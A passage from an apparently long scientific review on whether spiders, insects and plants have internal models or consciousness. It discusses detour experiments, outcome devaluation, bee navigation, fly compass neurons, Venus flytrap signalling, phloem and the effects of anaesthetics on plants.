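The experiment used six pairs of arrangements, and the two in each pair differed only in which dish held the lure. The spiders chose the correct pole significantly more often in five of the six pairs, and Mallatt and colleagues report that correct choices usually outnumbered wrong ones by between two and four to one. In the remaining pair, very few spiders chose any pole when the lure was in one of the dishes. Some correct routes began on the opposite side of the cylinder from the lure, and some began beyond the start of the wrong route. Neither walking towards the lure nor taking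 the nearest pole can therefore explain the results, and Tarsitano and Jackson looked for other simple rules that could explain them but found none.

Many of the 624 spiders chose neither pole, and most of these wandered about and left. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that a spider attempts a detour only if it can make out the route with enough confidence. This limits what the experiment shows about spiders in general, but does not explain why the spiders that did choose were usually right.

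It is less clear how much a spider remembers. Hill (1979), in *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus*, proposed a simpler account of detours by other jumping spiders, in which the spider remembers where the prey is and heads for a visible object that might give access to it, such as part of a plant. The routes that began by leading away from the lure seem to require more. But before climbing down, each *Portia* turned and fixed its gaze on different objects around it. It could have planned its route without a map, by tracing the route by eye from the lure back to the correct pole and then remembering only which pole to climb.

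One result suggests that the spiders remembered more. Spiders on the wrong route gave up much more often than those on the correct one, even where neither group could see the lure. Almost half of the spiders on the wrong route gave up at the top of the first pole. A spider that remembered the layout might have noticed that the view from there was wrong, but Tarsitano and Jackson could not determine how the spiders knew they were on the wrong route.

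Cross and Jackson (2019), in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, placed prey behind a low wall on a platform surrounded by water, which *Portia* avoids. A long walkway always led to the platform, and some trials also had a short causeway. Without the causeway, 38 of 60 spiders took the walkway. When the causeway was present, 49 of 60 took that direct path. When the researchers replaced the prey with pieces of dead leaf, none of 49 spiders took the walkway.

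The spiders could not see the prey after they left their viewing tower, so those that took the walkway must have retained some information about what was behind the wall. The choice between walkway and causeway is weaker evidence of planning, because a spider on the ground may still have been able to see whether the causeway was there. Cross and Jackson tried to limit this problem by counting only spiders that went to one of the paths without hesitating.

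Cross and Jackson define planning as relying on an internal representation of the problem. They use "detouring" to mean only following an indirect path, whether or not the animal planned it. In *Arthropod Intelligence?*, Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) also cite expectancy-violation experiments, in which an animal finds something different from what it had reason to expect. If the mismatch changes its behaviour, the animal must have kept some record of what came before. Together, the experiments are good evidence that *Portia* uses an internal model to choose a route, though they leave the model's contents uncertain.

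### Changing what an outcome is worth

Another test asks whether an animal has stored the outcome of an action or only a tendency to perform it. Suppose that an action produces food 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, and that the food is worth 1. An animal with a habit stores a single value for the action, which experience has brought to 0.8. An animal with a model stores the chance of food and the worth of food separately, and multiplies them:

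0.8 × 1 = 0.8

As long as nothing changes, the two animals behave alike. Now suppose that the food makes both of them ill, away from the place where they learned the action, so that it is worth −1. The animal with the model can immediately recalculate:

0.8 × (−1) = −0.8

It should avoid the action the next time it has the chance. The other animal's stored value is still 0.8, and will change only when it performs the action again and gets a bad result. A common rule for such learning is

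new value = old value + a × (result − old value)

where a is the learning rate. If a is 0.1, the average value falls to 0.64 after one more try, and does not drop below zero until the seventh.

Psychologists call this an outcome devaluation test. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, in which rats learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and gave the rats the lever again. Rats with only moderate training pressed it less. The lever produced no reward during this test, because otherwise even a rat acting from habit could have learned from the spoiled reward to press less.

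Most of the insect experiments use classical conditioning, so they test a response to a signal rather than the choice of an action. In Mizunami's *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (2021), thirsty crickets learned that an odour signalled water. After four pairings in one day, the crickets drank as much as they wanted and then showed no significant preference for the odour. Control experiments indicated that they could still detect odours and were motivated to explore them. The response therefore depended on what water was worth to the cricket at the time.

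Longer training removed this flexibility. Crickets that had received four pairings a day for three days still preferred the odour after drinking their fill. Twelve pairings in one day did not have this effect, so the spacing mattered as well as the amount. Mammals also become less sensitive to an outcome's value as they practise an action, but Mizunami knew of no other case of this in classical conditioning.

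Mizunami also reports that honeybees responded less to a conditioned odour after experimenters had paired its sugar reward with bitter quinine, and that fruit flies responded less when they had already had enough sugar or water. The evidence from bees is mixed. *Toxic but Drank* describes a method in which bees first learn to associate an odour with sugar. The experimenters then touch sugar to the bees' antennae and make them drink something aversive. A control group receives the same sugar and drinks, but at unrelated times. In a related experiment, *Devaluation of sucrose 1 M*, which used 319 bees, swallowing quinine, lithium chloride or amygdalin did not reduce the bees' response to the sugar itself. This result is not evidence against an internal model, because the sugar apparently kept its value.

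Passing the test does not require an elaborate model either. In Mizunami's proposed circuit, neurons for the odour connect to neurons for the response, but at first the response also needs a signal from neurons that release octopamine, a chemical messenger. Satiety switches this signal off. With longer training, the direct connection becomes strong enough to produce the response alone. Consistent with this proposal, a drug that blocks octopamine stopped the response after short training but not after long training.

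A cricket with this circuit responds to the current value of water without calculating anything, because something like a switch turns off its interest in signs of water when it has drunk enough. Devaluing one food by making an animal ill is a harder test than satisfying its thirst, because a general switch for hunger or thirst cannot explain why the animal avoids only that food.

### Novel shortcuts: the dispute over bee maps

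An animal with a map of its surroundings should be able to travel directly between two places it has only visited on separate trips from home. Honeybees are the usual test case because they forage over long distances and return to a fixed hive.

A bee can often navigate without a map. As it flies, it can keep a running total of distance and direction, a process called path integration. If it flies 300 metres east and then 400 metres north, the total places home 500 metres away, roughly to the south-west. It can also remember what the landscape looks like from certain places and move to make its current view match a remembered one. Path integration already involves an internal state that stands for something out of sight, so bees have at least some kind of internal model. The dispute is over whether they also combine what they know about different places into a single map.

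To test whether a bee navigates by path integration or by an internal map, experimenters catch it and carry it somewhere else in the dark. The bee cannot track this journey, so if it relies on path integration, it should fly off as though it had not been moved. In 1986 James Gould reported that bees caught as they left the hive for a familiar feeding site flew directly towards that site from an unfamiliar release point, and he concluded that they had a map.

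Fred Dyer repeated the experiment in 1991 with release points that offered different views. Bees took the shortcut when they could see landmarks from their usual route. When Dyer released them in a quarry, where those landmarks were hidden, they flew in the compass direction that would have been correct from the hive. This suggested that Gould's bees had recognised a view.

The case that bees use a map became stronger when researchers could follow whole flights. In 2005 Randolf Menzel and colleagues used radar to track displaced bees over fairly flat ground. The bees usually first flew in the direction they would have taken before capture, then searched. After searching, many flew straight home from places where they had not been trained, and some went by way of the feeder.

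A bee could find its way home without a map if it had linked each remembered view to a direction home, measured from the sun. James Cheeseman and colleagues tested this explanation in 2014 by anaesthetising bees for several hours, which shifted their internal clocks so that they misjudged direction from the sun. The bees set off in the wrong direction, but after correcting course they got home as quickly and accurately as other bees. Cheeseman's group took this as proof of a map. Allen Cheung and colleagues replied that the bees could still have used familiar features of the landscape. Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner had already shown in a 2011 simulation that an insect could take new shortcuts using separate memories, without a central map to combine them.

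A returning honeybee performs a dance that indicates the direction and distance of food from the hive. In 2023 Menzel's group reported an experiment in which they caught bees that had followed a dance and released them elsewhere. The bees first flew roughly in the direction the dance had indicated, but their later searches were biased towards the food's true location. If they had learned only a direction and a distance from the dance, they should have searched around the spot where those led from the release site.

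This makes a map more plausible, but the dispute is hard to settle by removing cues. Even an animal with a perfect map has to see something familiar to know where on the map it is, so a bee with no landmarks will be lost whether or not it has a map. If some landmarks remain, they may have guided the bee directly. The best experiments therefore test cases where the two explanations predict different mistakes, which was the aim of the anaesthesia experiment.

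The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* (2026) describes experiments in which bumblebees solved a new problem involving objects without being taught the solution. Like taking a shortcut, solving the problem went beyond repeating a trained action, and it raises the same question of whether the bees foresaw the result or were guided step by step by something they could see.

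### Finding the model in the tissue: heading cells in flies

Behavioural tests can only suggest what internal structure an animal has. In the fruit fly *Drosophila*, researchers have found a simple internal model, watched it operate and altered it.

A ring-shaped region near the middle of the fly's brain contains neurons that indicate which way the fly is facing. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded these neurons in flies that walked on a floating ball, with their heads held still and a visual display around them. At any moment, one part of the ring was more active than the rest. As the fly turned, this "bump" of activity moved round the ring, keeping a steady relation to the landmarks on the display.

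After the researchers turned the display off, the bump continued to move as the fly turned in the dark and stayed in place when the fly stood still. It gradually became less accurate, as one would expect if the fly was updating its estimate of its heading from its own movements, without external cues to correct the errors. An experimenter could still estimate how far the fly had turned from the bump alone.

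A signal can track a fly's heading without the fly using it, so researchers also had to intervene. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to stimulate neurons at a chosen point on the ring. A new bump of activity appeared there and the old one faded, so the ring indicated a different heading. The neurons evidently compete, so the ring can represent only one heading at a time.

Other experiments connected the signal to behaviour. In 2018 Ysabel Giraldo and colleagues studied flies flying at a constant angle to an artificial sun. When the researchers silenced the compass neurons, the flies could no longer keep to such angles and tended to fly straight towards the sun, which is something close to cue-following. In 2024 Peter Mussells Pires and colleagues identified other neurons that represent the direction the fly is trying to go. By activating different groups of these neurons, they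 could control which direction a walking fly headed.

The fly's compass signal is much better evidence of a model than a detour or a shortcut, because it persists in darkness, researchers can decode it, and a fly can use it to hold directions it has not held before. But the compass represents only an angle, not a map of the room or a prediction of what the fly will find if it turns left.

### Whether plants predict

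Paco Calvo and the neuroscientist Karl Friston argued in *Predicting green* (2017) that plants have internal models too. They drew on predictive processing, a theory in which a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. An organism can also reduce the errors by acting to make its input match its predictions. Plants sample their surroundings by growing. In Calvo and Friston's account, this growth depends on predictions about the causes of what the plant senses, which makes its behaviour anticipatory.

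They based the argument on Friston's free-energy principle, which they took to imply that any self-organising system must embody a model of this kind. If so, a plant has a model for the same reason that a bacterium does. This resembles the weak sense of "model", in which any good regulator has one. Virgo and colleagues developed their theorem partly to clarify one of Friston's arguments, although they do not know whether the two are precisely related. An argument that applies to every organism cannot replace evidence that plants store and use information about things they cannot sense.

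Lawrence likewise writes that all organisms use external clues to predict the future, and gives the example of birds that migrate when the days shorten, before the cold arrives. But a bird can prepare for winter this way without any internal state that represents winter, because natural selection has favoured birds that leave when the days reach a certain length. Cross and Jackson, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, distinguish between plans that natural selection has built into an animal, plans the animal learns by trial and error, and plans it works out before acting. Much of what people call prediction in plants could be built in by natural selection.

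The most striking evidence for the stronger claim comes from climbing beans. In time-lapse films, a young bean shoot can seem to reach for a nearby pole as it circles. In *The dynamics of plant nutation* (2020), Vicente Raja, Calvo and colleagues compared how regular, predictable and complex the movements of bean shoots were with and without a pole to climb, and found support for the idea that a pole influences them. In *Plant sentience* (2023), Carls-Diamante suggests that this footage may refute the old belief that plants cannot control their movements, but considers it highly speculative to affirm or deny that plants are sentient or cognitive.

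If a pole changes the shoot's movements before contact, the plant must be detecting it, perhaps by the light it reflects or blocks. But the pole was present throughout the trials in which it had an effect, so a shoot that continually adjusted its growth to some cue from the pole could produce the same movements as one that had stored the pole's position.

Mallatt and colleagues make this objection to all the evidence for proactive behaviour in plants. They argue that when roots, shoots and vines grow towards a goal, they always sense and follow a stimulus trail, much as *C. elegans* follows a smell, and that no experiment has removed the trail as Tarsitano and Jackson did for spiders. The objection is justified for the bean evidence, but it doesn't show that plants would fail such a test, because nobody has run one on them.

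To test whether a climbing plant stores the position of a support, an experimenter could let a shoot begin to approach a pole and then take the pole away. If the shoot kept growing towards the empty spot, it might have stored the pole's position, or it might be finishing a bend it had already begun, because differences in growth between the two sides of a stem take time to even out. In a better version, the experimenter would turn the plant or block its direct path after removing the pole, so that the shoot had to make a new movement to reach the same place. The controls would be shoots that had never been near a pole.

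However, plants can do some things without an outside cue. Young sunflowers follow the sun from east to west and turn back towards the east at night. In 2016 Hagop Atamian and colleagues moved sunflowers into a room with constant light from overhead, and the plants kept swinging from side to side for several days. They had no outside cue to follow, so "reactive" does not describe this behaviour well.

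The sunflower's internal clock meets the persistence condition, and researchers can read the time from the activity of its genes, so it comes closer to a strong model than the bean's search for a pole does. But the clock continues a familiar rhythm, as the slime mould may do when it slows down before an expected cold spell, and there is no sign that the plant can use the clock to find a new way of reaching the light.

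### What an internal model leaves open

An organism can use an internal model without deliberating, because it may never compare the predicted results of different actions. The fly's compass only needs to indicate how far the fly is facing from the direction it is trying to go, and the fly can turn until the difference disappears. Even an animal that passes a devaluation test might have predicted the result of only one action. *Portia* is a better candidate for deliberation, because it surveys two routes and chooses one before it moves. But if it finds the correct pole by tracing a path back from the prey, it never has to imagine where the other path would lead.

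The step from a model to experience is larger. A car's navigation system can keep estimating the car's position in a tunnel without a satellite signal. An engineer can read the estimate, and the system can use it to suggest a route the driver has never taken. It therefore has a model in the strong sense, but few people would conclude that it feels anything. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a similar point about citing Conant and Ashby's theorem in support of machine consciousness. The theorem concerns what effective regulation requires, so it does not show that having a model is sufficient for experience.

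Mallatt and colleagues nevertheless describe the spider's detour as "proactive, conscious behavior". The experiments support "proactive" much better than "conscious", which depends on their premise that planning from a mental map is a mark of consciousness. Some theories of consciousness do connect experience with simulating the world. If one of these theories is right, the detour is important evidence about whether the spider is conscious, but it cannot show which theory is right.

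The human brain can register a failed prediction without awareness, which is a reason for caution. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, describe how, when a single odd tone interrupts a run of identical ones, parts of the brain that process sound produce an error signal even in unconscious people.

In people, conscious awareness seems to be linked to a different signal, which higher areas of the brain produce when a longer pattern is broken. For example, a person might repeatedly hear three identical tones followed by a different one, and then hear four identical tones. The last tone matches the one just before it but breaks the longer pattern. Fruit flies also produce error signals when a flash of one colour interrupts a series of another, but researchers have so far tested them only with this simpler kind of surprise. Chittka and colleagues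 recommend testing insects with the longer patterns too. They think the evidence as a whole makes some form of experience in insects increasingly probable, though they accept that formal certainty is impossible.

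## Comparing plant tissues and signals with nervous systems

Nobody in the dispute over plant consciousness claims that plants have neurons. Baluška and Yokawa (2021), in *Anaesthetics and plants*, insist that plant neurobiologists never have, and claim that plant cells share many properties that biologists first found in neurons. If some plant tissue performed the functions of a nervous system, the absence of neurons would matter much less.

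### How a plant fires an action potential

A living cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, with the inside negative. In an action potential, this voltage suddenly collapses and then recovers, and the change spreads along the membrane or from cell to cell.

Scherzer, Huang and colleagues (2022) recorded action potentials from inside the cells of the Venus flytrap, a carnivorous plant whose leaves snap shut on insects (*Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap*). The cells rest at about −120 millivolts and fire if their voltage rises above −100. Each action potential lasts about a second and has four steps.

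1. Calcium flows into the cell's fluid, from outside and from internal stores.
2. The calcium opens channels that let chloride out. Chloride carries a negative charge, so its loss makes the inside less negative, and the voltage rises to about −20 mV.
3. The rise in voltage opens potassium channels. Potassium carries a positive charge, so the inside becomes negative again as it leaves.
4. Pumps clear the calcium, and the cell returns to its resting voltage after a brief dip to about −130 mV.

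A neuron's action potential starts when sodium rushes in through fast channels that plants lack. Potassium then leaves, so the neuron has swapped one positive ion for another. A plant cell loses salt during its action potential, and water tends to follow salt. Mallatt and colleagues therefore think that plant action potentials began as a way to regulate water, and they point out that green algae have them too. *Mimosa* fits this view. According to *Potassium extrusion by plant cells* (2024), calcium rises sharply in the joints of its leaflets just before they drop, and water moves from one side of the joint to the other.

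These differences count against the "electrochemical equivalency" between plants and animals that Calvo and two co-authors described in 2017. But they do not settle much about consciousness, because a signalling network could use calcium and chloride, and evolution often adapts old mechanisms to new functions.

Mallatt and colleagues also compare the signals' speeds. The last column below gives the time each signal would take to travel 30 cm, if it got that far.

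| Signal | Speed | Time to travel 30 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Animal action potential | 0.5–100 m/s | 0.003–0.6 seconds |
| Plant action potential | 0.04–0.6 m/s | 0.5–7.5 seconds |
| Plant variation potential | about 0.001 m/s | about 5 minutes |

The fastest plant action potentials travel slightly faster than the slowest animal ones, and nobody knows how fast a process has to run to be conscious. The low firing rate of plant cells is a more serious limit, because neurons carry information in the rate of their pulses. A flytrap cell can fire at most about once a second. In most other plants, an action potential lasts more than a minute and the cell cannot fire again soon afterwards. *Potassium extrusion by plant cells* adds that only a few seed plants seem able to transmit action potentials.

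Variation potentials, the slow waves that follow wounding or burning, are the nearest thing plants have to the nerve signals that lead to pain. In humans, those nerve signals travel along slow fibres at 0.5 to 2 m/s, at least 500 times as fast as variation potentials. A variation potential lasts more than five minutes, weakens as it spreads, and varies a good deal in size and timing. The plant cannot produce another for at least ten minutes. The wave can signal that damage has occurred, but a series of them could carry very little detail about it.

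### How a Venus flytrap counts touches

Even so, the flytrap can do a lot with electrical pulses. Each trap has six trigger hairs, three on each lobe. Bending a hair by more than about three degrees, which takes a force equal to the weight of about three milligrams, sets off an action potential. The first pulse causes no visible movement, but the second closes the trap. With the third, the plant begins to make the hormone jasmonate, and after the fifth it produces digestive enzymes and the proteins that take up nutrients from the prey. A struggling insect supplies the extra touches, so the plant seldom wastes enzymes on an empty trap.

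The count starts in the hair, where two kinds of channel open when the membrane stretches. One lets calcium in and the other lets negative ions out. After a slight bend, Scherzer and colleagues saw calcium rise only in the narrow zone where the hair flexes. After a stronger bend, the calcium seemed to trigger the release of more calcium, and the signal spread through the base of the hair and across the trap.

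In 2020, Hiraku Suda and colleagues engineered flytraps that glow when calcium rises, to find out how the plant keeps a trace of the first touch. A touch raised the calcium in the lobe, and the level then fell gradually. A second touch within about 30 seconds added to the remaining calcium, and the trap closed when the total passed a threshold. After a longer gap, too little calcium remained for the second touch to bring the total to the threshold.

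A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that each touch adds one unit of calcium, and that the amount left after t seconds is e^(−t/30). Just after a second touch, the level is

1 + e^(−t/30)

In a simple model of the Venus flytrap, each touch raises a level that then decays, and the trap closes if the level reaches 1.37. Two touches 10 seconds apart raise it to 1.72, so the trap closes. Two touches 60 seconds apart raise it to only 1.14, so the trap stays open. The numbers are illustrative, but a trap that works this way can respond to the second touch without anything in it that represents the number two.

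The calcium in the hair does not last long enough to do this. Scherzer and colleagues found that it fell to its resting level in two phases, with time constants of 0.55 and 4.3 seconds. Even at the slower rate, only about a thousandth would remain after 30 seconds. The lasting trace is therefore probably in the lobe. The later counts act through the slower processes of hormones and gene activity, so the trap may well have more than one store.

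This is memory in the sense that one touch changes the response to the next. The trace outlasts the touch, and an experimenter can read it from the glow, so it meets two of the conditions for an internal model in the strong sense. But as far as anyone has shown, it can only trigger a fixed series of responses.

The flytrap is also unusual among plants. Scherzer and colleagues describe its action potential as the most nerve-like in the plant kingdom, and it appears only when the trap matures. They recorded a slow wave but no action potential when they wounded a trap that had not yet opened for the first time.

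### Wound signals and shared molecules

Wounding one leaf of thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*) causes other leaves to make jasmonate and switch on defence genes. Pavlovič (2024), in *Touch, light, wounding*, reviews how the signal reaches them. Damaged cells release glutamate, which opens channels in other cells and lets calcium in. A wave of calcium and voltage change then travels through the plant's veins to other leaves. In plants that lack two of these channels, GLR3.3 and GLR3.6, the wounded leaf still responds but the signal does not reach the others. Applying glutamate to a leaf imitates a wound.

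GLR stands for "glutamate receptor-like", because the channels are related to the receptors through which glutamate excites neurons. Baluška and Yokawa write that in both plants and animals, glutamate makes membranes more excitable and GABA, another neurotransmitter, makes them less so. They also argue that long-distance electrical signals join the plant into a single cognitive self.

Glutamate acts as a neurotransmitter in animals because one neuron releases it in small, brief doses onto particular neighbours. In a wounded plant, it spills from broken cells. There is evidence that it then moves with the sap, and also that other cells release it as the pressure in the veins changes. In 2023 Gao and colleagues found that wounding also releases an enzyme that travels through the veins and produces a substance that changes the voltage of cells in distant leaves. The botanist Ubaldo Ricca had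 argued in 1916 that a chemical in the sap must carry such signals.

Plant signalling looks more like a hormone moving through the bloodstream than a message travelling along a nerve. Robinson, Blatt and colleagues likewise conclude in a 2023 commentary that plant veins are better compared with blood vessels than with a nervous system. Calcium waves also travel through the muscle in the walls of animal blood vessels, and nobody takes them as a sign of thought.

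Plants and animals can share a molecule because both inherited it from single-celled ancestors that had no nervous system. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, give the example of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that finds plant roots to infect by swimming towards the GABA they release. Some similarities evolved separately. Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020), in *Anesthetics and plants*, note that the plant receptor for GABA has a different evolutionary origin from the animal one.

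The critics can also overstate their case, because plants do use relatives of the receptors found in brains for rapid communication. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues suggest that glutamate and GABA serve hormone signalling in plants, and that their receptors seem to lie on membranes inside the cell. But the wounding experiments show that glutamate receptor-like channels also help an electrical signal pass from leaf to leaf. Still, nobody has found a plant tissue that connects such signals as a brain does.

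Dołȩga, Siekierski and Cleeremans (2023) argue that to demonstrate plant sentience, researchers would have to find both behaviour like that of sentient creatures and functional counterparts of the mechanisms that cause it. Advocates of plant sentience have proposed two main candidates for these counterparts, the root tip and the phloem network.

### The root tip as a command centre

The Darwins based their 1880 comparison on experiments with young roots. As Pecere relates, when they pressed, burnt or cut the tip on one side, the part above it bent away. The tip responded differently to a harder object on one side and a slightly softer one on the other, and when two stimuli acted at once, one overrode the other. The Darwins said they were comparing functions, since the tip receives impressions and directs the movement of neighbouring parts.

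Baluška, Stefano Mancuso and two co-authors revived the idea in 2009 as the "root-brain hypothesis". They cited evidence that a root without its cap keeps growing in its previous direction whatever lies ahead. This shows that the cap is necessary for steering, but removing it would have the same effect if it were only a sense organ, just as a blindfolded person walks into things despite having an intact brain.

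The modern hypothesis is more anatomically specific than the Darwins' comparison and places the command centre in the transition zone, just behind the root tip, between the region where cells divide and the region where they lengthen. Baluška and Yokawa report that cells there use a lot of oxygen and that several of their activities oscillate in step. The cells also recycle vesicles (small membrane packets) at the walls between them. Baluška and Yokawa call these contact areas "plant-specific synaptic domains" because neurons recycle vesicles at synapses.

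Mallatt and colleagues reply that microscopy has revealed no clear synapses in plants, and that cells in the transition zone are immature, whereas working neurons are fully developed. They also object that cells do not stay in the transition zone, because a root grows by adding cells near its tip, which leaves older cells further behind. In maize, the zone's entire population moves into the next region about every 4.7 hours, which they consider incompatible with the stable networks that consciousness needs. The figure comes from a personal communication by the plant scientist Wendy Silk, and the rate would differ in other species and growing conditions.

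The objection is strong against long-term memory stored in connections between particular cells of the zone, because those cells soon leave it. It is weaker against a brief experience, which might need a network to last for only a few seconds. Arriving cells could also take over the activity of the ones they replace. However, nobody has shown that root cells pass on information this way, and Mallatt and colleagues note that hormones, calcium and other ordinary signals are enough to turn a growing root.

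Taiz and colleagues also point out, in a passage Pecere quotes, that regulation goes on all over the plant, not only at the root tip. Calling the whole plant its own command centre would make the comparison with a brain useless.

### The phloem as a nerve network

Some advocates of plant consciousness agree that plants have no command centre and look instead for a network spread through the whole body. Phloem is the obvious candidate because it carries electrical signals over long distances. Its conducting cells, the sieve elements, join end to end to form tubes, which run along the stem in bundles. Cross-links connect neighbouring bundles in places. In their 2017 article, Calvo and his co-authors said they suspected that phloem becomes more cross-linked as a plant ages, and that memory could lie in the number and properties of these links.

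A typical neuron in the human brain contacts about 10,000 others, but phloem bundles mostly run in parallel, without branching, between one leaf joint and the next. According to Mallatt and colleagues, the cross-links that do form are no more elaborate than those between an animal's blood vessels.

The youngest parts of a stem and newly germinated seedlings have no cross-links. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because the behaviours that advocates cite most often, such as circling and bending towards light, take place in growing tips. The best-known evidence for plant learning comes from peas that Gagliano and colleagues trained as seedlings only days old. If cross-linked phloem makes a plant conscious, those seedlings probably weren't conscious. Mallatt and colleagues also ask why consciousness would be missing at the most vulnerable stage of life. That argument is less convincing,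 since young organisms often lack abilities that would help them.

Many researchers think consciousness in animals depends on recurrent signalling, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Mallatt and colleagues make the critics' main objection, which is that nobody has ever detected such electrical feedback in phloem or any other part of a plant. Legumes do have a two-way exchange between root and shoot, which controls how many nodules of nitrogen-fixing bacteria they form. But only its first, local steps are electrical, and small proteins in the veins carry most of it.

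How much this absence of feedback means depends on how hard researchers have looked for it, and there is little sign that they have looked hard. Mallatt and colleagues cite no experiment designed to find feedback in phloem. Draguhn and colleagues say that plant signalling runs one way "as far as we know", citing a personal communication from Rainer Hedrich, a co-author of the flytrap study. Hedrich is well placed to know, but his impression can't replace a systematic search. Mallatt and colleagues also warn that electrical signalling is far less understood in plants than in animals. They direct the warning at people who see similarities to neurons, but it applies equally to claims that plants lack something.

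The usual experiment is also a poor way to find feedback. Researchers touch or wound a plant in one place and record whether a signal arrives in another. To detect feedback, they would have to record in both places and show that the first signal's arrival triggers a return signal that changes what happens at the source. Showing that signals can travel in both directions would not be enough. In the flytrap, any trigger hair can send or receive a signal, and touching one raises calcium levels in the other two on the same lobe. But this is a single wave that spreads in all directions, and nothing suggests that the other hairs send a signal back. A proper search looks feasible, since calcium imaging can now follow signals across a whole leaf.

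### What ether does to plants

By the 1870s, scientists had found that surgical anaesthetics stop plants from moving. Darwin tried ether and chloroform on flytraps and sundews, and the French physiologist Claude Bernard used ether on *Mimosa*. Bernard concluded that "what is alive must sense and can be anaesthetised, the rest is dead".

Yokawa, Kagenishi and colleagues revived this research in *Anaesthetics stop diverse plant organ movements* (2018). They filmed *Mimosa* leaves, pea tendrils, flytraps and sundew traps before, during and after exposure to various anaesthetics. All of these organs stopped moving and later recovered. Electrode recordings showed that ether abolished the flytraps' action potentials. Although the anaesthetics shared no chemical structure, all those tested on thale cress root tips disturbed vesicle recycling there.

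Scherzer and colleagues then located where the flytrap's signal fails under ether. They touched a trigger hair once a minute, and after the third action potential they filled the chamber with about 15% ether vapour. Within two minutes, the calcium wave no longer crossed the whole trap. Two minutes later it did not leave the hair, although the hair still responded almost normally. About seven minutes after they let in fresh air, the wave began to return, and it soon crossed the whole trap again. Glutamate did not restart the wave under ether, even at four times the dose that worked in fresh air. The researchers therefore suspect that ether blocks the glutamate receptor-like channels, but have not tested this directly.

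An anaesthetised flytrap therefore still detects a touch but cannot pass the signal on. Pavlovič, who worked on the 2018 study, finds the same pattern in other plants. When researchers wounded thale cress under ether, the damaged leaf's defence response was about a quarter of its usual strength, and the other leaves did not respond.

The latest experiment extends this to a movement that takes hours. Hřivňacký, Rác and colleagues (2026), in *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana*, lit dark-grown seedlings from one side with weak blue light. After eight hours, untreated seedlings had bent by about 50 degrees, but those in ether had hardly bent. Slower growth could not explain the difference, because the seedlings in ether still lengthened a little, and the loss of growth correlated only weakly with the loss of bending (r = 0.24). Forty hours after the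 ether was gone, the treated seedlings had caught up.

Light activated the seedlings' light receptor normally in ether, but a later step failed, in which the growth hormone auxin gathers on the shaded side and makes it lengthen faster. This step requires cells to move a transport protein called PIN3 to the correct part of their membranes, and in ether PIN3 stayed evenly spread. The test for auxin was imperfect, since only about half of the untreated seedlings showed a clear difference between the two sides even though all of them bent. But the PIN3 result supports the same conclusion, and ether also stopped seedlings from bending in response to gravity, which depends on auxin too.

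### From anaesthesia to awareness

Ether makes people lose consciousness and stop responding until it wears off. Plants exposed to ether also stop responding and then recover. Baluška and Yokawa hypothesise from this that plants under ether might lose awareness as people do. Reber, Baluška and a co-author make the argument more strongly in defence of cell consciousness, asking why a species that feels no pain would be sensitive to compounds that block pain.

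Draguhn and colleagues answer that these drugs disrupt so many processes in the cells of almost every organism that it is not surprising they stop plants from moving. The drugs alter ion channels, the microtubules that serve as a cell's internal scaffolding, and probably the membranes around the channels. They also interfere with energy production in animals and very likely in plants. They affect paramecia and fungi, and even firefly luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, when it is isolated from cells and membranes. In thale cress, ether changes the activity of more than half of about 21,500 genes and partly imitates heat stress.

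Baluška and Yokawa accept that anaesthetics have many targets, but say that this is no reason to exclude plants from research on how the drugs work. That is fair, since plants may well help to show how ether stops an action potential. But this does not require plants to be conscious, and it is not evidence that they are.

Some drugs' effects on plants also differ from their effects on human consciousness. Lidocaine numbs part of the body and leaves the patient awake, yet *Mimosa* becomes less responsive when its roots absorb it. Ketamine can make a patient unconscious, but it does not stop a flytrap from closing. Pavlovič, Ševčíková and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation*, found that ketamine weakened and shortened wound signals in thale cress without blocking them. The ketamine results do not count against plant consciousness,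 because the plant receptors lack two amino acids that hold the drug in place in the human receptor. The lidocaine result is more informative because it shows that a drug can make a plant less responsive through effects that leave human consciousness intact.

Stressed plants make anaesthetics such as ethylene, and Baluška has suggested that this could relieve their pain. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues reply that plants use such compounds to deter animals and infections, and keep them in sealed compartments until a cell breaks open. This is a good answer for stored drugs such as cocaine and morphine, but ethylene is a gas that acts inside the plant. Draguhn and colleagues give a better reply for ethylene, pointing out that plants produce it throughout their lives to regulate growth and ageing, even when nothing has harmed them. They still allow that Baluška's idea may deserve an experiment.

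An effect of anaesthesia would count as evidence of consciousness only if it resembled what happens in a brain in more specific ways. In people, anaesthetics leave some nerve signals intact. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* (2025) describes how drugs with different molecular targets all disrupt communication between the frontal and parietal regions of the brain, especially feedback from front to back. In the flytrap, by contrast, ether blocks the outward signal at its source.

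To test the argument from anaesthesia, researchers would first have to find electrical feedback in an untreated plant. They could then look for a dose that abolishes the feedback while the plant still detects stimuli and transmits signals outwards. If chemically unrelated general anaesthetics all had this effect, and local anaesthetics such as lidocaine did not, general membrane damage would be a poor explanation for it. Plants would then share with brains a feature that disappears when people lose consciousness. If ether only blocked outward signals, or if a thorough search found no feedback to block, the argument would have no support.

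*A litmus test for plant consciousness* (2025) proposes a different experiment, which nobody has yet run. It would measure how closely several electrical and other signals are synchronised in *Mimosa*, thale cress and Norway spruce. The paper predicts that ether will reduce this synchrony by at least 40%, because similar measures of brain activity fall by 40–70% when people lose consciousness under the anaesthetic propofol. But ether is already known to stop signals from spreading through *Mimosa* and thale cress. Blocked signals can't be synchronised, so synchrony would probably fall whether or not the plants had been aware.

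## Choosing structural criteria for consciousness

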